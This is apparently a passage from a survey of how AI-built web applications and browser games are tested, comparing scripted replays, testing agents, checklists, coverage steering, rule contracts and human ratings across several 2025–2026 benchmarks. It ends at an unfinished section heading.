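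In the original test, GPT-5 did best, getting 24.4% of the actions right. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later used the same protocol and measured 50.1% for GPT-5.5 and 50.9% for Kimi K2.6, each from a single attempt. The visual match score rose much less from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, from 64.3 to 68.9, so most of the progress was in behaviour.

Requiring a whole sequence of actions to work seems to expose more failures than judging three screenshots. On ArtifactsBench, which uses the screenshots, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 57.1 for static designs and 53.0 for the most interactive tasks. On IWR-Bench, which requires the whole sequence to work, it scored 68.4 for static pages and between 25 and 33 for the three interactive levels. This is only weak evidence because the tasks differ, but a judge that gives credit for code and appearance would naturally show a smaller drop.

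Steps in a sequence depend on each other, so a harness needs a rule for what happens after a failure. Guo and colleagues wrote a replay check that skips every action after the first one that fails, because a real user couldn't get any further. The score is the number of successful actions divided by the number of expected actions, including those skipped.

Suppose that a test of a shop has five steps and that only the "add to cart" function is broken. The harness could start every step from a prepared state (with a mug already in the cart for steps 3 to 5), carry on through the failure in one session, or stop:

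| Step | Prepared state for each step | One session, carrying on | Stop at first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the shop | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Add a mug to the cart | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 3. Open the cart page | Pass | Pass | Skipped |
| 4. Change the quantity to two | Pass | Fail | Skipped |
| 5. Place the order | Pass | Fail | Skipped |
| Score | 80% | 40% | 20% |

The same shop with the same fault gets a different score under each of the three rules. If only the last function, placing the order, were broken, the shop would score 80% under every rule. The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. A second shop with steps 4 and 5 broken scores 60% under every rule, so it ranks below the first shop when the harness grades steps independently and above it when the harness stops at a failure.

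Stopping also makes long tests harder. If each step works with probability p, regardless of the others, independent grading gives an average score of p. With n steps, stopping at the first failure gives

(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n.

For p = 0.8, this is 54% with five steps and 38% with nine. Under this rule, therefore, scores from tests of different lengths are not comparable, even for the same builder.

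Stopping the script at the first failed step makes sense for measuring how far a customer would get. It is too harsh when later steps don't depend on the failed one, for example when that step only switches the page to dark colours. Grading each step independently is more useful for listing what to repair, but it requires a way to put the application into each starting state. Under either rule, a harness should report skipped steps separately from failed ones, as Shen and colleagues do for tests that a crash prevents from running.

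Results for one small model suggest how much sequences matter. On Interaction2Code, an older benchmark in which every interaction is a single independent step, Guo and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B implemented 85.1% of the interactions. On IWR-Bench, the same model got 34.3% of the actions right. Some of this gap must come from differences in the tasks and in what counts as success, rather than from sequences.

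### When a valid page does not match the script

The main objection to fixed scripts is that they assume names and layouts, which vary between valid implementations. Chen, Guo and colleagues give the example of a search box, which can start searching when the user presses Enter, when they click a button, or while they type. A script that types a word and presses Enter may fail a page that expects a click, even though the request didn't rule that page out. A strict script could produce many such false fails.

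A script can instead identify controls by meaning. The scripts in IWR-Bench describe each control in words, such as the primary "Submit" button, and software finds the matching element. A copy can then move the button or change its internal name without failing. Three doctoral students watched the harness work through 100 randomly chosen pages and found errors in three, usually because a description was ambiguous, for example when two buttons had the same name. This low error rate shows that the harness usually followed the script, but not that the script was fair to every valid page.

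Matching buttons by meaning also can't help when the script's steps don't fit the application. If a shop requires a size before a shirt can go in the cart, a script without that step will fail even if it recognises every button. An agent that chooses its own actions could handle the extra step, but then the test would no longer be the same for every application.

Another option is to specify the interface in the request. One of RefCraft's example requirements is a navigation bar with the links Home, About, Services and Contact, in that order. A script can safely search for those four words, because a page without them hasn't followed the request. This works well when the client cares about the wording. But ordinary requests are rarely this detailed, and the more a request specifies, the less the test shows about whether the builder can work out sensible behaviour for itself.

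A tester can also write the script after seeing the page. In *MacroBench*, four models from 2024 and 2025 received excerpts of a site's code and wrote programs to carry out tasks on it. With up to two retries, they succeeded in 91.3% of 2,636 cases, so writing a script for a known page is no longer a serious obstacle. But someone who writes a test from the finished page may test what the page does instead of what it should do.

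The extent of this trouble depends on what the builder has seen. A fixed script is reasonably fair in IWR-Bench, because the video shows which control does what and a faithful copy will have the same controls. UI2App gives the builder only screenshots, so several designs can be equally faithful. For that reason, Chen, Guo and colleagues did not use a fixed script. Two front-end engineers listed which of seven kinds of interaction, such as filtering a list or validating a form, the screenshots imply. For 45 of the 95 applications, people then used what the models had built and accepted any version that worked.

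The scoring gives an interaction one point if it affects only part of a page, two if it changes shared data such as a filtered list, and three if its effect must persist on another page, as a cart's contents do. On three-point interactions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.8 out of 100 and the other five models scored 3.5 or less. A script is well suited to checking whether a product is still in the cart two pages later. But someone would have to adapt the script to each application, because the screenshots may not show whether one click should add a product or the shop should ask for a size first.

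## What do agents that explore a web application by themselves add?

An AI agent can handle steps that a fixed script leaves out, such as choosing a shirt size, and it may also find faults that nobody thought to list. But when a step fails, the harness has to determine whether the application or the agent caused the failure.

### How a testing agent works

A testing agent is a language model with tools for operating a browser. The harness shows the agent the current page, the agent picks one action, and the harness carries it out and shows the agent the result. This repeats until the agent declares the test finished or runs out of steps.

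In an online shirt shop, the agent might click "add to cart" and see the words "choose a size" beside a menu. It then selects medium, clicks again, sees the cart counter rise to 1, and opens the cart page to check that the shirt is there.

Harnesses differ in what they let the agent see. *MiniAppBench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the DOM and the source code but doesn't allow screenshots. The agent therefore can't see a ball a game draws on a canvas, though it can run code in the page to look up the ball's position. The agent in WebCraftBench reads a simplified DOM, and after each action receives only the parts that changed.

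An agent also needs time to choose each action, and a game keeps running in the meantime. Cookie, the grader that Yang and colleagues built for Cookie-Bench, therefore has a harness that pauses the application while the agent deliberates. The harness also moves the mouse gradually and types at a human pace, because some controls respond differently to instant input.

The hardest part is interpreting unexpected results. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks for browser agents assume that the software works, so an agent that gets an unexpected result assumes it made a mistake and tries again. A tester has to consider that the application may be broken. If nothing happens after a click on "add to cart", the agent should probably try once more in case it missed the button, and report a fault if that fails too. Similarly, Cookie's instructions tell the agent to note that nothing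 changed and move on if the page looks identical three times in a row while it is waiting for something.

### Agents that work from a checklist

The simplest way to direct an agent is to tell it what to check. *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has 647 test cases for 101 website requests, with 4 to 11 per request. A test case names an operation and the result that should follow, but not the buttons to press. GPT-4o drafted the cases, and two doctoral students revised them. An agent called WebVoyager then tries each operation on the finished website and answers yes, no or partial. If it runs out of steps, it has to give a verdict anyway. Lu and colleagues estimate that a human tester would need about 10.8 hours for the full set, at a cost of $378.

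In May 2025, the best existing model, DeepSeek-R1, passed 27.8% of the cases, and a smaller model that Lu and colleagues trained for the job passed 38.2%. Those scores have since been surpassed. *WebViSE* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 56.8% for Claude Opus 5, with half credit for partial answers. Some of the remaining failures may be the testing agent's fault, because Lu and colleagues ran it on a 32-billion-parameter model to save money, and a weak tester will sometimes fail to find a function that works.

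MiniAppBench gives its agent a looser list. The benchmark has 500 requests for small applications such as simulations, games and planners, and for each request a language model writes notes on what to check, under three headings:

- **Intention** covers whether the application does what the user wanted. A pendulum simulation should swing at regular intervals and conserve energy.
- **Static** covers what the grader can establish without using the application, for example that a weather page has labelled fields for temperature, humidity and location.
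- **Dynamic** covers behaviour over several steps. The agent might add a task to a to-do list, mark it as complete and check that it leaves the list of active tasks, then try to add a task with no name.

The agent scores each heading from 0 to 1, and an application passes only if every score is at least 0.8. The agent uses the notes to guide its inspection, but it can still accept an application that satisfies the request in a way the notes don't describe.

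Zhang and colleagues tested how much each part of this harness contributes by removing one part at a time and comparing the verdicts with those of experts. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in their table, whose precision and recall columns appear to be swapped. Every row uses the same sample of applications, so the share that worked should be the same throughout. The columns as printed imply that it ranges from 8% to 67%, depending on which part was removed, while swapping them gives about a third in every row.

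| Version of the harness | Applications graded | Working, according to experts | False passes | False fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 183 | 62 | 9 | 10 | 89.6% |
| Without the source code | 167 | 55 | 12 | 37 | 70.7% |
| Without the browser agent | 182 | 62 | 7 | 54 | 66.5% |
| Without the notes | 163 | 57 | 59 | 6 | 60.1% |

Removing the notes hurt the agent's grading the most. The agent could still use each application and read its code, but it accepted 110 of 163 applications, and experts had rejected more than half of the 110. An agent seems inclined to accept whatever it finds when it has to work out for itself what to expect.

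Without the browser agent, the grader's errors were mostly rejections of working applications: it failed 54 of the 62. This is surprising because the usual worry about static grading is that it passes broken applications. Perhaps the grader gave low dynamic scores to behaviour it could not observe, and one low score is enough to fail an application. If so, running the applications helped mainly by letting the grader pass those that worked.

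The complete harness agreed with experts on 90.7% to 94.5% of verdicts in a separate comparison covering 600 outputs from three models. Agreement would probably be lower on new applications, because Zhang and colleagues used the same experts' labels to help choose the judging model and the 0.8 threshold. If the threshold rises to 0.9, accuracy on GPT-5.2's applications drops from 92.3% to 68.6%.

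A model can write the checklist. In *WebTestBench* (2026), the agent first turns the request into a list of at most 20 items, each with an action and an expected result, and then tests them. A model also wrote the notes in MiniAppBench, using guidelines written by experts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from writing down expectations before the test starts, whoever writes them.

However, any checklist written in advance has gaps. For example, a tester who checks an online shop's language setting and cart separately is unlikely to discover that changing the language empties the cart.

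### Exploring first and scoring afterwards

Cookie grades applications in three stages, without a checklist for individual requests. First, a model that can read both images and text receives a screenshot, the source code and any error messages, and gives provisional scores out of 8 for functionality and aesthetics. An agent then explores the page while the harness records the screen and sound continuously. The agent gets the same instructions for every request, which are to use the application and report what happens without evaluating it. Finally, a model goes through the recording and the list of actions, names the problems it finds, and adjusts the provisional scores. A major problem normally lowers a score by one point, a minor one by half a point, and a critical one by at least two.

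Yang and colleagues separate the last two stages, an approach called deferred scoring, because a judgement made halfway through a test can bias how the grader interprets everything after it. In Cookie the deferral is only partial, because the final judge receives the provisional scores and the reasons for them. The judge also has instructions to keep any fault found in the code unless the recording shows the feature working.

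Zhang and colleagues tried a stricter separation for 55 requests for graphics. One model described the page without seeing the request, and a second compared that description with the request. Withholding the request made the grader much stricter but only slightly more accurate. Over the outputs of three models, false passes fell from 25 to 4, false fails rose from 8 to 22, and accuracy rose from 80.0% to 84.2%.

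Cookie's instructions limit what it can find. In real-time games, it tests the basic controls but does not try to finish the game. In the apple-catching game described earlier, it would probably notice that the start panel never goes away, but it would have no reason to keep playing until the end screen, where the score is wrong. It also skips extreme inputs and assumes that logins and stored data work.

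The final judge must not treat an untested feature as broken. For example, if half a minute of recorded play shows no victory, the judge should not deduct points for a missing way to win. This is fair to the builder, but it means that a delayed failure lowers the score only if the agent reaches it or the first stage spots it in the code. The scale is also lenient about some failures that the agent finds. For a page that has everything the user asked for except working buttons, the suggested score in the instructions is 3 to 4 points out of 8 for functionality.

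A checklist usually gives an application credit for a function only if the agent sees the expected result. This difference may partly explain why Claude Opus 5 got 56.8% on WebGen-Bench but 94.9 out of 100 on Cookie-Bench in Sun and colleagues' tests. The requests also differ, and the Cookie-Bench score includes aesthetics, so the size of the effect is unclear.

A judge that waits until the end can still misread the evidence. In the *Super Mario* game, the final judge reported that the agent had tried several times to jump the first gap. The published log of 27 actions contains only two jumps, one to test the control and one to avoid an enemy, and it ends with the agent walking to the edge and planning to jump. The log therefore doesn't show whether the gap is too wide.

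### What Cookie's comparison with people can separate

To measure how much each stage contributes, Yang and colleagues had four models answer each of 132 requests, producing 528 outputs. People scored every output for functionality and aesthetics, and ranked the four outputs for each request overall. The researchers then compared the outputs in pairs, six per request. Cookie's ratings match people's on a pair if both place the same output higher or both rate the two as equal.

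| Version of Cookie | Functionality | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code only | 29.5% | 52.0% | 53.8% |
| Source code and one screenshot | 32.1% | 36.5% | 56.7% |
| Interaction, without a first impression | 52.0% | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Interaction, with a score after every step | 35.2% | 28.0% | 40.6% |
| Full pipeline | 52.9% | 54.6% | 61.6% |

The published table also splits these results into static and dynamic pages and gives the difference between each version and the full pipeline. All 36 differences match the table's values. For the aesthetics of static pages, the version with one screenshot scores 55.0% and the full pipeline 54.5%, so the accompanying text's claim that the full pipeline leads on every split is slightly overstated.

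The gain on functionality looks large, at 20.8 points over the version with one screenshot. But the full pipeline also adds the interaction, the list of actions, a screenshot for each step, the video, the sound and a second round of judging, all at once. No version interacts with the page without recording it, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from using the application and how much from watching the video. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues would have to give the final judge the same sessions with the step-by-step screenshots and the action list, but no video.

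The version that scores after every step shows that interaction is not enough by itself. Its agent uses the page, but agreement on functionality is only 3.1 points higher than with one screenshot, and overall agreement is well below that of reading the source code. How the grader turns evidence into a score seems to matter at least as much as collecting it. By contrast, the first impression adds less than one point on functionality.

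Ties make the functionality column hard to interpret. If neither people nor the grader ever rated two outputs as equal, random guessing would agree with people half the time, so 29.5% suggests that ties are common. A grader that reads only the code may give full marks to several outputs that people can tell apart, and each such pair counts as a disagreement. Once the grader finds a few defects by running the outputs, it will give fewer equal scores, and its agreement will rise even if it often gets the order wrong. Part of the 20.8 points could therefore come from breaking ties.

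The overall column is probably less affected, because people ranked the outputs instead of scoring them separately. The full pipeline gains 7.8 points there over source code alone and 4.9 points over source code with one screenshot, which is about 39 of the 792 pairs. Running the applications apparently helped, but the full pipeline still disagreed with people on more than a third of the pairs.

### Steering by code coverage

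An agent that plans its own test may stop too early. It can click through the menus it notices, conclude that it has seen everything, and miss an entire function. WebCraftBench, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues at Tencent, tackles this by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's code that has run:

statement coverage = statements that have run at least once / all statements.

Its harness adds counters to the code, which supply both numbers after every action. If three actions in a row run no new code, the harness passes the code that has not yet run to a separate model, which suggests in plain language what to try next. The exploring agent gets the suggestion but never sees the code. It continues until it declares the test complete or has taken 100 steps.

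Suppose that a user asks for a shop in which the code SAVE10 takes 10% off an order. The builder writes this function, which has four statements:

```
function orderTotal(price, quantity, code) {
  let total = price * quantity;
  if (code === "SAVE10") {
    total = total - 10;
  }
  return total;
}
```

The agent orders a $100 lamp without a discount code. Three of the four statements run, so coverage of the function is 75%. Because the subtraction did not run, the second model suggests entering SAVE10 at the checkout. The agent does this, the total changes to $90, and coverage reaches 100%.

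The price of the $100 order is also correct, because 10% of $100 is $10. But the function subtracts $10 rather than 10%, so a $40 order would cost $30 instead of $36. Full coverage does not require a $40 order. Even if the agent placed one, the counters would only record that the subtraction had run again, and someone would still have to notice that $30 is wrong.

Coverage counters also can't detect code that the builder never wrote. The toolbar icons in GPT-5.4's text editor had no code attached, so there was no unexecuted statement to reveal the fault. In *Strata Keepers*, the game that charges the player twice for entering a zone, the code for both charges runs and counts towards coverage. Coverage is therefore useful for deciding where to explore next, but a separate oracle has to check whether the results are right.

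In WebCraftBench that oracle is partly a checklist of 5,088 acceptance criteria for the 369 requests. Liu and colleagues withhold the criteria from the exploring agent so that it doesn't limit itself to the listed features. After the exploration, the harness merges near-identical pages into a map of the states the agent reached and the actions that connected them. A judging agent starts from this map, searches the recorded pages and actions, and decides whether the application meets each criterion. Other judges score the usability of the whole session and the aesthetics of selected screenshots.

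Liu and colleagues tested the steering on 360 applications built by Claude Opus 5, exploring each with and without suggestions. With suggestions, the median function coverage, the share of functions that ran at least once, rose from 91.9% to 94.3%. The number of applications below 90% fell from 139 to 99, and the number at 100% rose from 38 to 52. The number below 70% barely changed, from 17 to 15. Most of those applications had a fault that blocked exploration, such as an entry page that immediately reported an error, so very low coverage may be a sign that an application is broken.

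These gains are modest, partly because the agent already reached most of the code by itself. Function coverage is also a weaker measure than statement coverage. In the shop, the order function would have counted as fully covered after the first purchase, before anyone had tried the discount. The suggestions may also have kept the agent working for longer, in which case raising the minimum number of steps might have helped too. Most importantly, the experiment showed that the agent reached more functions, but did not test whether this helped the grader find more defects or agree more often with people.

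The main experiment compared 17 models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first overall and in usability, GPT-5.6 Sol in aesthetics, and Kimi K3 in meeting the criteria. The scores are relative to the other models in the test, because the raw numbers depend on the judge. When Liu and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7, but 130 of the 136 pairs of models stayed in the same order.

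### Why the agreement figures are not comparable

Liu and colleagues also compared their harness with human votes. They sampled 200 sessions from an internal website where people choose between two applications built for the same request. In 197 of these sessions, both applications were usable. The harness's choice matched the human voter's in 168 of the 197, or 85.3%. For a sample of this size, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

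The gap between this figure and Cookie's 61.6% doesn't show that coverage makes the better grader, because agreement depends heavily on which pairs a grader has to judge. WebCraftBench agreed with people on 48 of the 65 pairs where its scores for the two applications were closest (73.8%), and on 120 of the other 132 (90.9%). The same harness could therefore get a result anywhere in that range, or outside it, depending on how many close pairs the sample contained. Cookie had to order all four outputs for every request, including any that were nearly equal.

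The human judgements differ too. For WebCraftBench, six more people reviewed every vote and corrected those that seemed careless, and two others rechecked a fifth of the votes. This should have removed some noise that no grader could have predicted. Cookie's overall figure comes from rankings of four outputs and allows for ties, while WebCraftBench's comes from a choice between two. The requests, the builders and the judging models also differed.

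MiniAppBench's figures of 90.7% to 94.5% instead measure how often the grader and the experts gave the same pass or fail verdict on a single application. Experts failed 81.5% of the applications built by GLM-4.7, the weakest of the three models, so a grader that rejected every one of them would have agreed with the experts 81.5% of the time. The harness's 94.5% is a real improvement on that baseline, but only by 13 percentage points.

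A fair comparison would run all three graders on the same applications and check them against the same human judgements. It should also test WebCraftBench without its coverage suggestions, because its 85.3% reflects the whole harness, including the checklist and the judges.

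## How are generated games tested through play?

Most web applications wait for the user, but many games keep running while the tester chooses a move. Cookie's harness avoids this by pausing the game. *Towards LLM-Based Automatic Playtest* (2025), which uses a model to test match-three puzzles, instead lists games with time limits, such as car racing, as a limitation of its method.

Chance and skill also limit what play can test. If enemies appear at random, the same key presses may win one round and lose the next. A tester who keeps losing on level one can't easily tell whether it is broken or merely hard, and learns nothing about later levels or the rules for late rewards and endings. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) describes a generated text game that ran for 300 steps without crashing, although nobody could have finished its main quest, which still contained conditions from an older template. A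 static check of the quest caught this fault, which did not show up in the 300 steps of play.

A good player isn't necessarily a good tester. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that a tester has to reach the relevant behaviour and recognise when it is wrong. An agent trained to maximise its score may repeat one safe route and never use the optional mechanics or recover from a mistake. Some developers therefore reward testing agents for novelty instead of winning, or give them different play styles.

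### One label for a whole game

WebGameBench (You et al.) gives each game a single label. Each of its 111 tasks has a specification that covers the controls, rules, scoring, ending and restart, and that is fixed before any agent starts building. The specifications contain an average of 36 behaviours that a tester could observe separately. The coding agent makes one attempt at each task.

The grader is another agent, running on GPT-5.4, that receives the finished game's web address and the same specification. It has up to two hours to play the game in a real Chrome browser. After briefly trying the game, it derives a list of checks from the specification. For each check, it records the state beforehand, its action and the visible result, then marks the check as passed, failed or unverified. It may read the code to explain a failure, but not to prove that something works. To test situations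 that are rare or occur late in the game, it may prepare the state in advance. On a board or canvas, the effect of a click must appear where the player clicked.

The grader then chooses one of three labels. "Excellent" means the game meets its main requirements completely and reliably. "Usable" means the main path is playable, with defects outside the core. "Unusable" means a player can't open the game or can't complete its core loop. Elsewhere, "playable" can imply a much lower standard. *RTSGameBench* (2026), for instance, counts a generated strategy game as playable if it launches, even if the enemy waves never appear, and scores behaviour separately.

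Among the models available in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 76.9% of its games at least usable and 20.2% excellent. These are shares of the 104 games that received a valid label. The seven games without one were all among the harder tasks, and counting them as failures would lower the usable rate to 72%. Across all models, about three quarters of the games at the two easier levels were usable, compared with 52% at the third level and 13% at the hardest, though the hardest level has only seven tasks.

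To check the grader, five people reviewed 43 of the games, and each game was tested twice independently. They called a game usable if they could start it, control it, see the rules and score respond, and reach an ending. The grader agreed with them on whether a game was usable 66.7% of the time at medium reasoning effort, 82.1% at high effort and 85.0% at the highest. The improvement amounts to about seven games, so its true size is uncertain.

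Even at the highest effort, agreement on the exact label was only 50.0%. The percentages fit 40 graded games better than 43, perhaps because a few received no valid label. If 40 games were graded, the grader and the human reviewers differed on 20. Six disagreements were about whether the game was usable, and 14 were about whether it was excellent or merely usable. In 12 of those 14, the reviewers chose "excellent" and the grader chose "usable".

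The grader was stricter than the human reviewers, but it isn't clear which was right. The reviewers' criterion was getting through the game, while the grader checked each game against the whole specification and may have found real defects that the reviewers missed. You and colleagues sensibly rely on the automatic labels for usable rates and recommend human review for the excellent rate. By the reviewers' standard, more than 20.2% of Opus 4.7's games might have been excellent.

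### A fixed contract of rules

A developer can't tell from a single label what to repair. Lee and colleagues grade each rule separately in A2Z GameSpec-Bench, which has 100 game design documents. Half describe small games and half describe big ones with many interacting systems. The big documents average about 26,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Language models and ordinary code together derive a contract from each document before anyone inspects a game. The contract lists rules, each with its conditions, trigger and effects, and records which rules depend on which others. It also lists invariants, which must hold throughout. The building agent receives the design document but not the contract.

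Keeping the contract fixed matters because a model that writes its own checklist changes it from run to run. Lee and colleagues had a model grade the same unchanged games five times from the document and the code. For a typical game, only 35% of the items in one run's checklist matched an item in another's. But the scores differed by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the test would have looked stable from the scores alone.

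*GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead builds its checklist after all the models have finished. An agent lists the events in every model's version of a game, and people edit the combined list into one rubric. This rubric can give credit for good ideas that the request didn't mention. But it also depends on which models took part, and it might omit a feature that all of them left out.

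Lee and colleagues check their contract in three ways, with equal weight in the final score: reading the source code, replaying fixed inputs, and adaptive play. In the source score, a rule counts for more if other rules depend on it. Its weight is

w = α + (1 − α) × log(1 + D) / log(1 + D_max),

where D is the number of rules downstream of it, D_max is the largest such number in the game, and α is set to 0.5. Suppose that the apple-catching game has three rules. Catching an apple adds points, a score of 10 makes the apples fall faster, and the background turns red while they fall faster. The first rule changes the score, which the second inspects, and the second changes the speed, which the third inspects.

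| Rule | Rules downstream | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Catching an apple adds points | 2 | 1.00 |
| A score of 10 speeds up the apples | 1 | 0.82 |
| Fast apples turn the background red | 0 | 0.50 |

If the code for adding points is missing and the rest is perfect, the weighted score is (0.82 + 0.50) / 2.32, or 57%. If only the red background is missing, the score is 78%. With equal weights, both games would score 67%. The harness then multiplies the weighted score by the share of invariants that hold.

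The weights make little difference in practice, changing the source scores by 0.38 points out of 100 on average and by 3.71 at most.

The dependencies between rules matter more. If catching an apple adds no points, the score never reaches 10, so the code for the other two rules never runs. Two of the three rules pass when judged separately, but none passes if the rules it depends on must pass too. Lee and colleagues scored 100 games by GPT-5.6 Sol both ways. On average, 72.4% of the linked rules passed when judged separately, but only 22.7% passed along with every rule they depended on.

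The 22.7% is calculated from judgements about source code, so it doesn't mean that players found the other 77.3% of rules broken. A link records only that one rule changes something another rule checks, and a fault in the first doesn't necessarily block the second. The percentage would also fall somewhat along any long chain, as it does in browser tests that stop at the first failure. If rules failed independently, a rule with three or four others upstream would count as working only 20% to 27% of the time.

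The links can also help locate hidden faults. If a rule's code looks right but a rule directly upstream has a defect, both may be worth testing. Lee and colleagues checked this on 2,185 rules that play had clearly shown to be working or broken, 560 of them broken. The rules whose code had received less than full marks included 398 of the broken ones, or 71.1%. Adding the rules with a defective direct predecessor raised this to 449, or 80.2%.

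However, the list of rules to inspect also grew, from 771 to 1,114. Adding the same number of the remaining rules at random would have found about 39 more broken rules instead of 51, for a total of about 78%, so using the links was only slightly better than adding rules at random.

### Fixed replays and adaptive play

A fixed replay is scripted driving in which every input also has a set time. Lee and colleagues use about 20 scenarios per game. The scenarios are the same for every agent that builds the game, but each agent supplies its own inputs because each build needs different ones. The recording is easy to judge because the judge knows exactly when each input occurred. But if an enemy moves differently, a recorded jump may miss its platform. An agent that gets the timing wrong could also lose marks for a game that works.

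The judge sees only selected frames of the recording. Frames taken at regular intervals may miss a brief response, and a short window may end before a delayed one. In *Blackout Dispatch*, for example, a confirm button should become available only after the player has assigned two tokens, and frames taken at regular intervals missed the moment when the button was available. Lee and colleagues therefore let the judge use the input log to request frames around particular events.

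A test on 50 games compared the two methods using equal numbers of frames. Another model judged which method's frames better supported the judge's reasoning. It rated the two equally good in 69.4% of the 4,102 comparisons and chose event-based selection in 60.5% of the rest. The test didn't measure whether the judge's verdicts became more accurate.

In adaptive play, a coding agent writes a small program that repeatedly reads the game's state and chooses the next key press or mouse movement. The program is ordinary code, so it can react far faster than a language model could. A separate model then checks the recorded run against each rule and marks the rule as satisfied, violated or unverified. The method requires that every game exposes its state through an interface, so it wouldn't work unchanged on an arbitrary web game.

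On ten of the big games, Lee and colleagues also tried an agent that uses a language model to pick every action. With up to 200 actions per attempt, it reached about 22% of the games' milestones on average. Its milestones were also less informative than rule checks. For example, the agent received credit for reaching a new area in *Toybox Rider*, but in the recorded run from adaptive play, the game sent the player back less than three seconds later.

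Even an adaptive program reaches little of a long game if it has to start from the beginning. Normal play gave a clear verdict on 35.3% of the rules in small games but only 8.2% in big ones. Tests that start from prepared states raised the overall figure to 74.4%. The playtest score counts an unverified rule the same as a broken one, so a low score can mean either that the game is faulty or that the tester didn't get far enough.

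Playing the games often gave different results from reading their code. Play confirmed 76.8% of the rules that got full marks for their code, but it also showed that 25.7% of the rules that got no marks for their code were satisfied. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had almost identical source scores (68.5 and 68.4), but GPT-5.5 was 11.4 points ahead on the average of the replay and playtest scores.

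Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score, but that was only 77.0 out of 100, even though 98.7% of its games compiled and ran. Lee and colleagues checked the model that issued these verdicts against a larger model instead of against people. The two models agreed on about 90% of verdicts on fixed recordings of play. This is evidence that a cheaper model can replace a more expensive one, but both could make the same mistakes.

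### Revising games with the results

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the contract check results help an agent repair its games. GPT-5.6 Sol revised its versions of the 50 big games twice. In one condition, it received comments from a reviewer that read the design document and the code. In another, it received the results of all three contract checks, with evidence for each failure. The games averaged 67.0 with the reviewer's comments and 74.3 with the contract results.

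When given the contract results, the agent fixed defects that remained when it was given the code reviewer's comments instead, such as the wrong Hull value in *Abyssal Chain*. But the comparison favours the contract, because the same contract supplied the feedback and set the final score. An agent told which requirements it failed should do better when the harness checks those requirements again. We can't tell from the experiment whether players would have liked the revised games more.

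### People who play before they rate

*AAAWorld* (Zhou, Ma et al., 2026) uses player ratings to evaluate 3D browser games built by coding agents. The agents' task is to build original games that borrow the core mechanics of commercial ones. A rater reads about the commercial game, watches a video of it, plays the generated game and scores it from 0 to 100 for how close it comes to the commercial game's quality. Raters also grade its stability, playability, visual quality and feedback to the player's actions. They don't know which model built the game.

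The main study collected 11,794 ratings of 979 game versions from 63 raters, with at least ten ratings per version. GPT-6 Astra led on each of the three main groups of tasks, with averages between 42.7 and 48.2. In a later test on 15 other tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 48.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra 45.0. On the study's scale, a score below 50 means a game is clearly worse than similar games.

The ratings mostly reflect first impressions, because the median session lasted 73 seconds. That is long enough to notice unresponsive controls or an ugly scene. In the one-minute apple game, a session of that length would only just reach the second round, where the clock runs too fast. A level that becomes impossible after ten minutes would hardly affect the ratings.

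Zhou and colleagues also had an agent test each game in a browser against a checklist of 41 items, such as whether the keys respond and whether the game restarts cleanly. The checklist score had a rank correlation of only 0.174 with the human ratings among the games that ran, and 0.025 among the 715 versions that scored at least 80 on the checklist. On the easiest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the checklist (86.8 to 82.0) but lower with players (40.9 to 46.6).

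Checking rules could still help predict what players like. The 41 items are nearly the same for every game, and strong models pass most of them, so the list can't separate a good racing game from a dull one. A contract written for one design contains much more specific checks. Comparing Lee and colleagues' scores with ratings like these would be a fairer test, but nobody has done it yet.

A stronger reason for caution about checklists is that revising games using checklist results can lower their human ratings. In a further experiment, GPT-6 Astra revised its games for 15 tasks three times, using either Codex or OpenCode as its coding tool. When it received checklist results after each round, the games' checklist scores rose by 3.5 points with Codex and 4.5 with OpenCode, but their human ratings fell by 3.7 and 3.0. When it received players' scores and comments instead, the human ratings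 rose by 5.2 and 4.9.

Some players had given feedback on an earlier version of a game and later rated its final version, which may have inflated the gain from player feedback. Excluding those players reduced its lead over checklist feedback from 8.9 to 3.7 points with Codex and from 7.9 to 5.0 with OpenCode. The first versions had already scored about 88 on the checklist, so checklist feedback may have led the agent to work on the last few items and damage things that players had liked.

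### A reviewer trained on human ratings

Human ratings are slow to collect, so Zhou and colleagues trained models to predict them. They tested two arrangements on games made for tasks not used in training. In one, a model with 35 billion parameters scored each game from 16 frames of a recording of a person playing, and its scores differed from the human scores by 7.45 points on average. In the other, a model with 9 billion parameters played the game and scored its own session, with an average error of 7.85 points.

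We can't tell from the gap between the two errors whether watching or playing works better, because the models differ so much in size. The reviewer that plays also has the harder job, since it has to find its way through the game before judging it. A fair comparison would use the same model in both roles.

Both errors are far smaller than the untrained models' errors of about 25 to 36 points. But much of this improvement probably comes from learning how low human scores usually are. Training hardly helped the reviewer decide which game was better. On the recordings, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.383 with people's, compared with 0.381 for untrained GPT-6 Astra.

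An error of 7.45 points is less impressive than it first looks, because guessing the average score every time might do nearly as well. The published gains imply that the ratings of GPT-6 Astra's first versions for the 15 revision tasks had a standard deviation of about 9 to 11 points, so a reviewer that gave all of them the average score would miss by roughly 7 to 8.5 points. The average would probably fit the reviewers' test games less well, because those came from a wider range of models.

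The reviewer that plays the games itself improved more with training. When people's ratings of two games for the same task clearly differed, it ranked the games in the same order as people did 69.8% of the time, up from 61.4% before training.

### Enjoyment and difficulty

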